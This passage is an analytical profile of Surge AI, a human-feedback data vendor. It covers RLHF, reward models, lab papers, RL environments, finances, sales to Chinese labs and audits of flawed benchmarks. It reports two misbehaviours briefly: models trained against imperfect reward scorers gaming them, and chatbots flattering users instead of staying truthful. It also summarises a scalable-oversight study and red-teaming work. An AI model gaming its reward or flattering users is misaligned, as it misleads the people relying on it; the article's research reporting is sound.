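# Edwin Chen and Surge AI: supplying human feedback data to frontier AI labs

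## Who is Edwin Chen, and what does Surge AI sell?

Surge AI is a San Francisco data vendor, a company that sells human judgments to AI developers. Edwin Chen founded it in 2020 and still runs it. Its main customers are frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. AI Engineer's *Surge AI*, a directory entry drawn from company sources, lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as customers. Surge pays people, called annotators, to write example answers, compare and grade AI models' answers, and build practice tasks. The labs use the results to train and test their models. Surge reported about $1.2 billion in revenue for 2024, and Chen says it has taken no outside funding.

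Labs buy this work because a language model's initial training gives it little guidance on which of two fluent answers a person would find truer or more useful. In that training, the model gains knowledge and fluency by learning to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. A computer can check the results of some tasks, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. But a person has to judge a legal summary or a reply to an angry customer, and a model trained on those judgments will also learn their mistakes.

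### From Twitter search to a company

Chen grew up in Crystal River, a small town in Florida, and studied mathematics, computer science and linguistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Accounts differ on whether he graduated. According to Contrary Research, a venture firm's research arm, Chen left in his third year to join Clarium Capital, Peter Thiel's hedge fund, and never returned. MIT News refers to him as "Edwin Chen '08", which places him in the class of 2008 but doesn't quite confirm that he earned a degree. After Clarium, he spent about a decade at Twitter, Google and Facebook, where he worked on advertising, recommendations and content moderation.

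Chen's work at Twitter included a problem that prefigures Surge AI. When news breaks, people search for phrases that meant something else the day before, and software trained on past searches cannot interpret them. *Improving Twitter Search with Real-Time Human Computation* (Chen and Jain, 2013) describes Twitter's solution. A program detected sudden spikes in searches for a query and sent it to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where people said what category it belonged to and whether it referred to a person. For example, "Big Bird" might average zero searches a day and then jump on the evening of October 3, 2012, when Mitt Romney named the Sesame Street character in a presidential debate. Once a worker had categorized the query as "politics", Twitter could show ads from the two campaigns instead of ads for a children's cartoon.

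The choice of judges mattered most. Chen and Jain wrote that Amazon's standard filters let careless workers through, and that the usual defences (planting questions with known answers, or comparing workers statistically) took time and did not suit open-ended questions. In-house staff did good work, but only during regular hours. So Twitter picked a small standing pool of the best crowd workers, gave them forums and chatrooms, and trusted them enough to act on a single answer. Chen and Jain gave no accuracy figures for the pool, so we have only their word that it did better. Surge went on to sell a recognisably similar service, built on selected and trusted workers.

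In *Surge*, the post that announced the company, Chen (2020) described waiting three months for 10,000 rows of labeled text and finding that half the labels were spam. He had built human-evaluation platforms at YouTube and Twitter, and he saw a workforce in the many educated people the pandemic had just left at home or out of work. The post is a sales pitch and does not name the vendor, but the complaint matches the one from 2013.

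Chen started Surge AI with "a couple million" of his own savings, according to Contrary Research. Andrew Mauboussin, a Harvard computer science graduate who had led machine-learning work against spam and manipulation at Twitter, joined in August 2020 as the first engineer. His team built the labeling and quality-control systems. The early product was broader and more modest than the current one. On an older version of its site, Surge AI offered individuals a free labeling tool and workers they could hire through it, for jobs ranging from marking the sentiment of text snippets to writing Python code.

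### How a choice between two answers trains a model

Surge became useful to frontier labs largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to give answers that people are likely to prefer. The model first writes two answers to a prompt, such as a request to explain why the sky is blue. An annotator reads both and records which is better. The lab uses many thousands of these records, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a single numerical score. The lab then trains the original model to write answers that score highly. Annotators don't read most of these answers because the reward model scores them instead.

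Annotators supply choices and the reward model has to supply scores, so the lab needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B. If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A scores one point higher, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so an annotator should prefer A about 73% of the time. A two-point gap gives 88%. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

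Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probability to the choices annotators made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave the recorded choice. Suppose the model scores A one point higher than B. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is about 1.31, and the correction is stronger. The penalty is the same whether the annotator chose B after careful thought or clicked it carelessly, which is the commercial case for paying more for better annotators.

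In the final step, reinforcement learning, a model that trains hard enough against an imperfect scorer will find answers that score well but serve people badly. To limit this in *WebGPT*, an OpenAI project that used Surge's annotators, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) subtracted a penalty whenever the model drifted from its starting behaviour. They also tried a simpler method that needed no further training, which was to generate 64 answers and keep the one with the highest score. People preferred the answers chosen this way to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from reinforcement learning.

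### The rest of the catalogue

Surge AI's *Products* page lists preference data among several products. A model needs examples to imitate before it can benefit from comparisons, so annotators write good answers or demonstrate tasks such as navigating a website. Training on these examples is called supervised fine-tuning. Rubrics are scorecards for a particular task. In Surge's example, a biography of Shakespeare earns five points for tracing his path from Stratford to the Globe and loses five for missing the playwright's mystery. Unlike a preference, which records only that one answer beat another, a rubric records what an answer was missing. A second AI model can use the rubric to grade answers, so an hour of an expert's time can score thousands of them.

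Annotators also red-team models by writing prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers. The lab uses the prompts that succeed to find and fix weaknesses. Surge AI's *Case Studies* page lists such adversarial testing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Surge also sells evaluation, in which people judge a finished model, and RL environments, which are simulated workplaces where an AI agent acts and receives an automatic score.

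Surge says its control over quality sets it apart from other vendors. Applicants join through DataAnnotation, the online platform Surge uses to recruit and pay annotators, and Contrary Research reports that they must first pass tests that mimic the job. Surge then slips hidden quizzes into the work, has people review samples, and uses machine-learning systems to monitor annotators' performance. It also matches people to tasks by field, and advertises that its annotators include doctors, lawyers, investment bankers and Fields Medalists. In 2013, Chen and Jain had found planted questions like these quizzes ill-suited to open-ended work, so human review presumably matters more for essays and expert reasoning. A buyer can't tell from these checks how many errors get through, and papers by Surge's customers are better evidence of that.

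### What the labs' papers credit to Surge

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems with written solutions, which OpenAI released in 2021 to train and test reasoning. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) report that they hired freelancers on Upwork for the first thousand problems and then worked with Surge to scale up. They thank the Surge team in the acknowledgments for performing the data collection. AI Engineer credits Surge with building the whole dataset, which slightly overstates its role, because OpenAI's researchers designed the dataset and gave the writers optional seed questions generated with GPT-3.

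The same paper also gives an estimate of the dataset's error rate. Workers other than the writer re-solved each problem, and the team repaired or discarded those where the answers disagreed. In a second round on a smaller subset, answers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems. Cobbe and colleagues used that figure as their estimate of the share with serious errors, and said subtler errors might be more common. For comparison, they cite inconsistencies in about 30% of entries in MathQA, an earlier dataset that other researchers had already corrected once. The 1.7% reflects both the writing and the checking, and the paper gives no separate figure for Surge's problems before the repairs.

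Training WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and quoted its sources, took harder work. OpenAI collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a text browser and about 21,500 comparisons between answers. Nakano and colleagues report that ten Upwork contractors provided around a quarter of the data and 46 Surge contractors provided around three quarters. The five most productive people provided about half of the data. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes and each comparison about 10, or roughly 5,000 hours in total. OpenAI ran its own paid trial and checked the trial work by hand.

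Pairs of WebGPT annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time, and annotators agreed with OpenAI's researchers 74% of the time. They disagreed this often even though most had degrees and they worked from a video and a detailed instruction document. Some of the disagreement is error and some is difference of taste, and better recruitment can reduce only the error. The data was still good enough that people preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

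Surge worked with Anthropic on an experiment in oversight, the problem of supervising a system that may know more than its supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes how participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions with an AI assistant that was knowledgeable but often wrong. They had to question it, catch its mistakes and settle on an answer. Chen and his Surge colleagues Craig Pettit and Scott Heiner are co-authors, credited with recruiting and managing the participants. Anthropic designed the experiment and provided the model.

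One group answered exam questions from many subjects, and another answered questions on short stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes for each. People working alone got 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions right. The model alone, with the best prompting method, got 66% and 67%. People working with the model did better than either alone, getting 75% and 77%. Only ten people took part, and the researchers dropped the top performer in each group for outscoring the model unaided, because the experiment needed people who knew less than the model. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which nobody supervising a superior system could do. Even when the exam group's combined vote reached the highest confidence level, it was right only 81% of the time, and Bowman and colleagues judged the method too weak for high-stakes use.

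Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic cofounder and another co-author, calls Surge "an excellent partner" in a testimonial that Surge AI publishes. Vendors choose their own testimonials, and the three papers are more useful because they show who did what. In all three, the lab designed the study and Surge supplied the people, whom it also managed in the last case.

### Simulated workplaces

Judging single answers suits a chatbot, but an agent, a model that uses software tools to do a job in many steps, can go wrong at any step. Agents need reinforcement learning (RL) environments, where they can practise tasks such as issuing refunds without affecting real customers. Surge had set up an internal organisation for RL environments by September 2025, and by August 2026 it was marketing them as its biggest product, according to Contrary Research.

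The one Surge has documented best is CoreCraft, a fictional online seller of computer parts with customers, orders, warranties and support tickets. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a January study by Surge staff including Chen, tested twelve models on 150 customer-support tasks there. People with customer-support experience wrote the tasks, and a language model graded the results against human-written rubrics. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, completed 61% of the tasks.

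The failures are more informative than the ranking. Amazon's Nova 1 Pro, looking for customers in the "gold" loyalty tier, entered "gold" as a customer's ID number. Three models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database spelled it "VortexLabs", and told the customer that the shop did not carry the cards. Given a message in which a parent wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived, GPT-5 failed to classify it as a return. Ritchie and colleagues sort such errors into five levels, which are, from lowest to highest, tool use, planning, adaptability, groundedness (keeping to the facts at hand) and common sense. They argue that weaker models fail at the lower levels and stronger ones at the higher levels. The examples make this plausible, but they left counting the failures at each level to future work. The ranking is also unclear on one point, because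 they put Gemini 3 Pro in a leading group of three but report 40% for it and 57% for the older GPT-5.

In a second study, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) tested whether CoreCraft could also be used to train models. They trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on a single pass through 1,000 tasks. The model attempted each task 16 times, each time in a separate copy of the company, which had over 2,500 records and 23 tools. A grading model then checked each final response against the rubric, and the reward was the share of criteria met, so meeting four out of five earned 0.8. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares the attempts at each task and makes the model more likely to act as it did in the better ones.

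The researchers tested the model on 150 CoreCraft tasks kept out of training, and it passed a task only if it met every criterion. They also ran outside tests that the model had not trained on.

| Test | What it involves | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, unseen tasks | the same simulated company | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL Simple | single calls to software functions | 91.5% | 93.5% |
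| BFCL Parallel | several calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | customer service at a different shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The gain on CoreCraft itself is about 17 more tasks out of 150. The skills also carried over to other benchmarks, at least for this model. Toolathlon provides the strongest evidence, because its tasks, such as grading coursework or managing servers, have little in common with customer support. Mehta and colleagues ran it three times, and the number of tasks the model solved in every run rose from 10 to 19 out of 108.

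The February paper's pass rates are not directly comparable with January's, because the task set had been changed and enlarged and a pass now meant meeting every criterion. Claude Opus 4.6 led in February with 30.8%, and GPT-5.2 passed 29.7%. Labs have since replaced all of these models, so neither set of scores applies to the agents of late 2026.

Surge draws a stronger conclusion from the training run than the evidence supports. Mehta and colleagues attribute the carry-over to realistic workflows, varied tasks and expert-written rubrics, all of which Surge sells. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a later Surge paper, argues that rubrics help because a score for each criterion gives training a more precise signal than a pass or fail. But Mehta's team trained only one model in one environment. It did not train a second copy on cheap machine-written tasks or with simplified rubrics,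 and lists both comparisons as future work. Without them, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the experts and how much any decent practice environment would have produced.

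## How did Surge grow without investors, and where does it stand now?

Surge could grow on Chen's savings because its biggest cost rises and falls with its income. It charges a fee for each project and pays annotators as contractors, who work on their own computers and earn money only when there are tasks. Startups usually raise capital to cover wages and rent before customers pay them, but Surge needed little. According to Contrary Research, Chen says the company was profitable almost from its first day. When a lab orders less work, the annotators lose income. A pending lawsuit over whether some of them are legally employees could make the arrangement more expensive for Surge.

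### High prices, few customers

Surge doesn't publish its prices, but Contrary Research estimates that they are from 50% to ten times higher than competitors' prices. The range is wide, probably because it covers very different kinds of work. Much of Surge's revenue comes from a few contracts. Meta reportedly spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, and a contract with Google grew to more than $100 million a year. If Google was already spending that much in 2024, the two companies accounted for about a fifth of Surge's $1.2 billion in revenue that year.

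The Google contract began with an unplanned two-hour call with one of Google's researchers. Surge has no sales team and prefers to pitch to the scientists who train the models, because they can train a model on the data and check whether it improved, while a purchasing manager mostly sees the price of each label. Surge can charge a premium only as long as researchers can see a difference. Most of its customers also buy from its rivals and can easily move work between suppliers.

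Contrary Research puts Surge's staff at 250 in 2024, including part-timers and consultants, while AI Engineer puts it at 110 in 2025. The lower number probably covers only regular employees. Neither includes the annotators, of whom Surge says it has more than a million. Even by the higher count, Surge billed $4.8 million per staff member. Scale AI, its best-known competitor, had about four times as many staff and billed less than $0.9 million per staff member. Contractors do most of the labeling at both companies, so the difference is mainly due to Surge's small head office staff.

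Chen cites Surge's small staff as an argument against venture capital. He calls most venture-backed Silicon Valley startups a "get-rich-quick scheme" and argues that founders who raise large sums feel obliged to spend the money, so they hire too many people. He has written that staying independent lets Surge put "research and rigor over theater and hype". Staying independent also left him with about 75% of the company.

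### What Meta's stake in Scale changed

Scale AI, founded in 2016, instead raised about $1.6 billion from investors. Its 2024 revenue was $870 million, roughly $330 million less than Surge's. According to TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology podcast, Scale was unprofitable that year but still held about $1 billion in cash. Few people outside the industry knew that Surge was the larger company until The Information profiled Surge after Meta's deal with Scale.

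In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing the company at about $29 billion. It also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run its new Superintelligence Labs. This alarmed Scale's other customers, because a lab's orders reveal much about its plans. To buy data that fixes a weakness, a lab has to describe the weakness and tell annotators what it wants the next model to do. According to SiliconANGLE's *Data labeling startup Surge AI reportedly seeking $1B in first capital raise* (2025), rival labs feared that their research and priorities would end up in Meta's hands. Scale promised to protect their data. Meta's shares carried no votes, but that gave labs little reason to stop worrying about leaks.

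Contrary Research reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts with Scale. Surge had no corporate owner and could take on the work. SiliconANGLE names OpenAI and Google among the customers Surge gained from Scale, but both already bought from Surge, OpenAI since 2021. The deal therefore probably brought Surge larger orders more than new customers. Nobody has published a figure for the increase.

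### A funding round that never closed

Within weeks of Meta's deal, Surge sought outside money for the first time. Reuters reported on July 1, 2025 that the company had hired advisers and wanted to raise up to $1 billion at a valuation of more than $15 billion. On July 30 Bloomberg put the valuation under discussion at $25 billion. In September Forbes estimated Surge's value at $24 billion and reported talks at $30 billion. The valuation under discussion had roughly doubled in under three months, although Surge had disclosed no new revenue.

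Forbes estimated Surge's value at $24 billion, which put Chen's three-quarter stake at $18 billion. That made him, at 37, the youngest member of the 2025 Forbes 400, the magazine's list of the richest Americans. The same stake would be worth about $11 billion at the valuation Reuters reported and $22.5 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, but no investor has paid any of these prices.

The talks were partly about raising money to buy shares from employees, who otherwise have no easy way to sell them, so they may be less of a reversal than they look for someone so scornful of venture capital. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, was less flattering, telling SiliconANGLE that self-funded companies can go only so far before they need more capital. Contrary Research found no announcement of a completed round as of August 2026, and Surge has carried on without the money, which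 counts somewhat against Mueller's view.

Later articles have blurred the difference between a valuation discussed in talks and one set by a deal. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) describes Surge as a firm "with a $30 billion valuation" and gives an unsourced 2025 revenue figure of $1.4 billion. Surge has published no revenue figure for any year after 2024, so this one is best ignored.

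### The rivals of 2026

Surge's competitors disclose more and have grown quickly. The table uses figures that Contrary Research collected.

| Company | Latest revenue figure | Latest valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Surge | $1.2 billion, full year 2024 | $24 billion, Forbes estimate, September 2025 |
| Scale AI | $870 million, full year 2024 | $29 billion, Meta's purchase, June 2025 |
| Mercor | $2 billion annualized, mid-2026 | $10 billion, October 2025; in talks at $20 billion, July 2026 |
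| Handshake | $1 billion annualized for its AI data business, 2026 | $3.5 billion for the whole company, January 2022 |
| micro1 | $500 million annualized, August 2026 | $500 million, September 2025 |
| Turing | about $300 million a year | $2.2 billion, March 2025 |

Mercor began in 2023 as a hiring platform and now matches lawyers, doctors and other specialists with AI labs. Handshake started as a recruiting site for college students and entered the data business only in 2025. By the table's figures, both seem to have caught up with Surge or passed it, but "annualized" revenue is one month's billing multiplied by twelve, which overstates what a growing company earned over the past year. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's account of a leaked financial document. Mercor reached the $2 billion annualized rate in June 2026, but its revenue for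 the first half of the year was $614 million. That was more than in all of 2025, so its revenue for the twelve months to June was less than $1.23 billion, at best about what Surge reported for 2024.

These are also gross figures, the amounts billed to customers before paying experts. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, so $2 billion a year leaves it about $670 million. Handshake's $1 billion is also gross, and it keeps much less after paying experts. Comparing one company's gross revenue with another's net revenue could make one of two equal businesses look three times as large as the other. Surge has not said how much of its $1.2 billion went to annotators. At Mercor's ratio it would have kept $400 million, and its higher prices may have let it keep more.

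Contrary Research calculates that Surge's $24 billion valuation was about 20 times its 2024 revenue. Investors were discussing Mercor at $20 billion, or 10 times its $2 billion in revenue. Contrary Research calls the two multiples comparable, but Mercor's is half of Surge's, even though Mercor was growing fast and had shown investors its finances. Surge may keep more of each dollar of revenue, or the 2025 talks may have taken place when investors were unusually excited.

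Estimates of the whole market are too unreliable to show where Surge stands. Contrary Research cites one of $2.6 billion for data labeling in 2026, which is less than the combined annualized revenue of Mercor and Handshake. Contrary's own estimate is $35 billion to $70 billion, based on the spending of the largest American cloud companies and a guess by the chief executive of Turing, which sells data, about the share of computing budgets that goes to data. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) provides a more useful comparison, reporting that each leading lab was spending roughly $1 billion a year on annotation. Surge's 2024 revenue was large by that measure, but Surge could have earned it without any single lab giving it most of that lab's annotation budget.

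### Sales to Chinese labs

Chinese labs also buy data from American vendors, and in August 2026 that trade became a political problem for Surge. Forbes reported on August 5 that Chen had travelled to China to meet lab executives, and that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, two data-labeling entrepreneurs gave Forbes that figure, based on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure is therefore second-hand, and it doesn't show how much, if any, of the money goes to Surge.

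The few company figures available account for only a small part of Forbes's $500 million estimate. AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from them, which would be $40 million a year even at its June revenue rate. If the estimate is right, Surge, Turing and others would have to earn most of the remaining $410 million. But it may be too high, since Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's entire budget for advanced training data at no more than 2 billion yuan, or about $300 million. Forbes may also have counted simpler labeling.

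The evidence about Surge in particular is thin but suggests the same. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarises two investigations. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, named Surge among nine companies connected with work for Chinese labs, but cautioned that its evidence varied by company. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, said it believed that Surge had sold RL environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these environments had played a major role in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Surge's researchers used GLM-4.6 in their CoreCraft training run, but anyone can download that model, so this is not evidence of a sale.

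Surge's only known reply, given to Forbes, is that it does not disclose its customers. When the New York Post asked later in August, neither Surge nor the other three named vendors responded. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) quotes Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, objecting that a government contractor "should not also be helping a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company build better AI". Surge would lose little if it had to choose between Chinese customers and US government work. It has worked for the US Army and Air Force, but *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (观察者网, 2026), citing Forbes, describes those contracts as small.

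McCaul's demand would affect only vendors that want government work. Dagher (2026) goes further in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, published in the legal journal Lawfare, arguing that the government can stop the sales under existing law. Dagher compares training data with advanced chips, which also go into every model but cannot be freely sold to China by American companies. Z.ai would be the obvious test because it is on the Commerce Department's Entity List under its other name, Zhipu. American companies need a licence to supply listed firms with goods or technology covered by export rules. The government would still have to show that a set of training tasks falls under those rules.

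Congress has examined the issue but not yet acted on it. In a joint report on Chinese AI models published on November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China found that American firms were helping to supply the data behind the models. The report's case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which use Chinese models but do not sell training data. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees cited the $500 million estimate as reported, not confirmed, so the congressional report adds no independent support for it.

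Scale has made its refusal to sell to Chinese labs a selling point. Writing for the company in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) says that Scale has turned down revenue to keep to this policy and that other military suppliers should do the same. The post appeared on December 5, while Scale's staff were meeting defence leaders at a conference, and Scale would clearly benefit from a rule that excluded Surge and Mercor from military work. But the same argument led customers to leave Scale in 2025. A lab's orders show where its research is going, and a vendor that also works for a competitor might pass that knowledge on, even if it never resells a dataset.

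Others have defended the trade more openly than Surge has. Roko's Basilisk says the deals look more like ordinary business expansion than a scandal. In *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI devt* (2026), the Chinese state-media outlet Global Times points to how little revenue is at stake. According to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Mercor's chief executive confirmed in December that the company has Chinese customers, put them at under 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. A small share of revenue is a fair answer to the charge that a company depends on China, but it does not answer McCaul, because even a modest dataset could help a lab if it is the right one.

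### Will the labs keep buying?

Surge has lost two notable customers, according to Contrary Research. Cohere, a Canadian lab and early client, saw "big lifts" in its models' performance from Surge's data but took the work in-house in 2023. OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025 but kept buying from Mercor and Invisible, so Surge appears to have lost that business to competitors rather than because OpenAI stopped needing human data. The timing is unclear, because OpenAI was reportedly moving work from Scale to Surge that same summer. OpenAI still cited one of Surge's benchmarks in July 2026.

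Labs can also replace some annotators with models. Meta relied heavily on AI to create and label training data for Llama 4, Contrary Research reports, although it had spent $150 million with Surge the year before. Models and annotators can coexist for a while if models take over the simple judgments and people keep the hard ones. That would suit a company selling expensive expert work better than one selling cheap labels, but it also means Surge has to keep finding tasks that models cannot yet do.

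Buyers are becoming stricter as well. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes labs that calculate the return on each purchase and blacklist vendors whose data makes no difference in ablation tests, which compare models trained with and without that data. If Surge's data is as good as the company says, such tests would justify its prices, but they would also expose any dataset that a cheaper rival could match.

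Spending is shifting towards RL environments, and Anthropic's leaders have discussed putting more than $1 billion into them in a single year. This weakens the advantage that let Surge grow without investors. A company can pay annotators after a customer orders the work, but it has to pay engineers to build a simulated workplace before a customer can train a model in it. Specialists such as Prime Intellect, which raised $130 million in July 2026, have investors' money for that. Even Handshake, which built its business on a network of students and graduates, now employs about 800 experts full time, according to Z Finance. Surge has its profits and existing customers, but its reluctance to raise capital may be a bigger disadvantage than it was in 2020.

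Fortson (2025), in *The army of fact-checkers marking AI's homework*, raises the worry that Surge's experts may eventually train the models that replace them. Chen suggested in July 2025 that human-level AI might take until 2040, which would leave them years of work. But he has an obvious interest in a long wait, and Surge's market could shrink well before then, because a lab can stop paying for human judgment in a field as soon as models judge well enough there. Surge's best hope may be that people remain useful for supervising models that know more than they do. The 2022 oversight experiment with Anthropic gave some support for this, but it used a model far weaker than those of 2026.

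## Is Chen right that labeled data and AI leaderboards are often unreliable?

Chen argues that a model learns whatever its makers score it on, so careless judgments and scores that reward attention-seeking produce worse models. In *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini*, a December 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, he said labs were teaching models to "chase dopamine instead of truth". He had worked on social media, where optimising for engagement filled people's feeds with clickbait, and he expects chatbots to flatter users for the same reason. He gave the example of an email he spent 30 minutes polishing with Claude before realising that it didn't matter. A model built to save his time would have told him to send it. He offered no measurements of how common this is.

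Chen also said, "I don't trust the benchmarks at all". Many contain wrong answers, and he said models could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still have trouble reading a PDF because clear-cut questions are easier to train for than messy work. Labs still try to raise their scores because business customers ask about rankings. Chen would instead have experts hold long conversations with a model and check its code and equations, a service Surge sells.

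The mechanism is sound, since RLHF pushes a model towards whatever the reward model scores highly. That doesn't establish how bad the scores are, but Surge has published three audits relevant to that question.

### Mislabeled emotions and silly answers

GoEmotions is a Google dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments, labeled with 27 emotions or "neutral". In July 2022 Chen took 1,000 comments at random and asked Surge's annotators whether the original label was reasonably accurate. Surge AI reports that the annotators found serious errors in 308. The comment "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." was labeled love. Chen blamed Google's method, because the labelers saw each comment without the forum it came from, and all were English speakers from India who might miss American slang and sarcasm.

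A random sample of 1,000 is large enough to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. But Surge's annotators saw the original label first, which can bias them towards accepting a plausible answer or towards finding fault. Having new annotators label the comments without seeing the original labels would have shown how often careful people disagree about an emotion anyway. In the audit, Surge doesn't say how many people judged each comment.

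Google had reason to think its labels were good. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) cited a statistical analysis as proof of the labels' quality. Three or five people rated each comment. According to figures reproduced in *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), at least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of comments, but at least three agreed for only 31%. Agreement doesn't refute Chen, though, because raters who don't know an idiom will misread it in the same way. His examples are convincing, but the 30% figure is only a rough estimate.

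It is also unclear how much such errors harm a model. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) describes a small test in which a language model revised suspicious labels before training. Changing 31 GoEmotions items improved results slightly, but similar changes worsened results on another emotion dataset. Thirty-one items are far too few to settle the question.

Chen's second audit, in December 2022, examined HellaSwag, a benchmark of common sense. Each question describes the start of a scene and offers four continuations. In one question, men are playing lacrosse, and the answer key counts "running side to side of the ield" as correct and "are in a field running around playing lacrosse" as wrong.

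Surge AI reports errors in 107 of 300 random rows, or 36%. Annotators flagged a row if another continuation seemed at least as good as the official one, or if a wrong continuation was recognizably wrong without reading the scene. That is a broad definition of error, because a question with an obviously wrong option can still have the right answer marked. Surge didn't report the two problems separately.

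Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, counted these flaws separately. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to review all 10,042 questions in the public test set and compared a sample of its classifications with those of human annotators. Gemini flagged 1.1% of questions as having the wrong answer marked correct, 8.0% as having more than one correct answer, and 85.1% as having utterly implausible wrong options. Surge's 36% therefore probably greatly overstates how many questions have the wrong answer marked correct and greatly understates how many have implausible wrong options.

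Chizhov's team then removed the scene or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" filler text. About 68% of models' answers did not change. One of the larger models, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, got about 84% right with the scene and 62% without it. Random guessing would have got 25%. Much of a HellaSwag score therefore measures skill at spotting badly written text.

This supports Chen better than his own audit does, but the scene still added 22 points to Qwen's score, so the benchmark isn't worthless. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* suggests that people who despair over flawed benchmarks should imagine having none at all.

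### What does 52% disagreement mean?

LMArena is a leaderboard built from visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one or declares a tie. In a December 2025 post called *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, Surge's research team said it had reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

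Taken literally, the 52% disagreement rate is damning. If there are no ties and one answer in each pair is better, a voter who flips a coin will disagree with a perfect judge half the time. LMArena's voters would then be doing no better than chance, or choosing for reasons unrelated to quality. Surge believes they skim for two seconds and pick the longer answer with more bold text and emojis.

But Surge doesn't say in the post how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them or how it counted ties. A sample weighted towards suspicious votes would inflate the figure. So would counting a disagreement whenever only the voter or only the judge called a tie. Under that rule, a voter choosing at random among A, B and tie would disagree with any judge two thirds of the time.

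Even careful judges may disagree about which of two good answers is better. In an interview for Weights & Biases' *The startup powering the data behind AGI*, Chen discussed why agreement between annotators fails as a measure for complex work such as poetry. By the same reasoning, a voter who disagrees with Surge isn't necessarily wrong.

Voters may also want something other than accuracy. On the forum Hacker News, one reader noted that LMArena asks visitors which answer best fits their needs, which might be entertainment. Another reader reported using only niche subjects they knew well to test models. Surge has published no reading times to support its two-second figure.

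The ranking can stay the same even if many votes are careless. Suppose 90% of people would prefer answer A after reading carefully, and carelessness flips 30% of all votes. A then gets 63% of the votes from people who prefer it (0.9 × 0.7) and 3% from the flipped votes of people who don't (0.1 × 0.3), for a total of 66%. On the Bradley–Terry model's scale, A's lead shrinks from 2.20 to 0.66. A is still ahead, but LMArena would need about 16 times as many votes to be equally sure of that.

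A shared taste for length and emojis does more damage. Suppose 60% of people would prefer A for its content, a lead of 0.41 on a log-odds scale, but B is longer and full of emojis, which adds one point to its score. A then trails by 0.59 and wins only 36% of votes. Collecting another million votes would only make the wrong order look more certain.

LMArena tries to remove this bias with a statistical correction called style control, which its founders discussed on Latent Space's *In the Arena*. It adds terms for differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula, to estimate how the models would rank if their answers looked alike. Surge's dismissal of such corrections as "alchemy" is too harsh, because a computer can count words and bold headings. But the correction can't remove a bias that nobody has measured, such as a taste for confident wording, and the cake-pan answer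 might still win. It can also overcorrect, because some answers are longer for good reason.

### Llama 4 and the labs' unequal access

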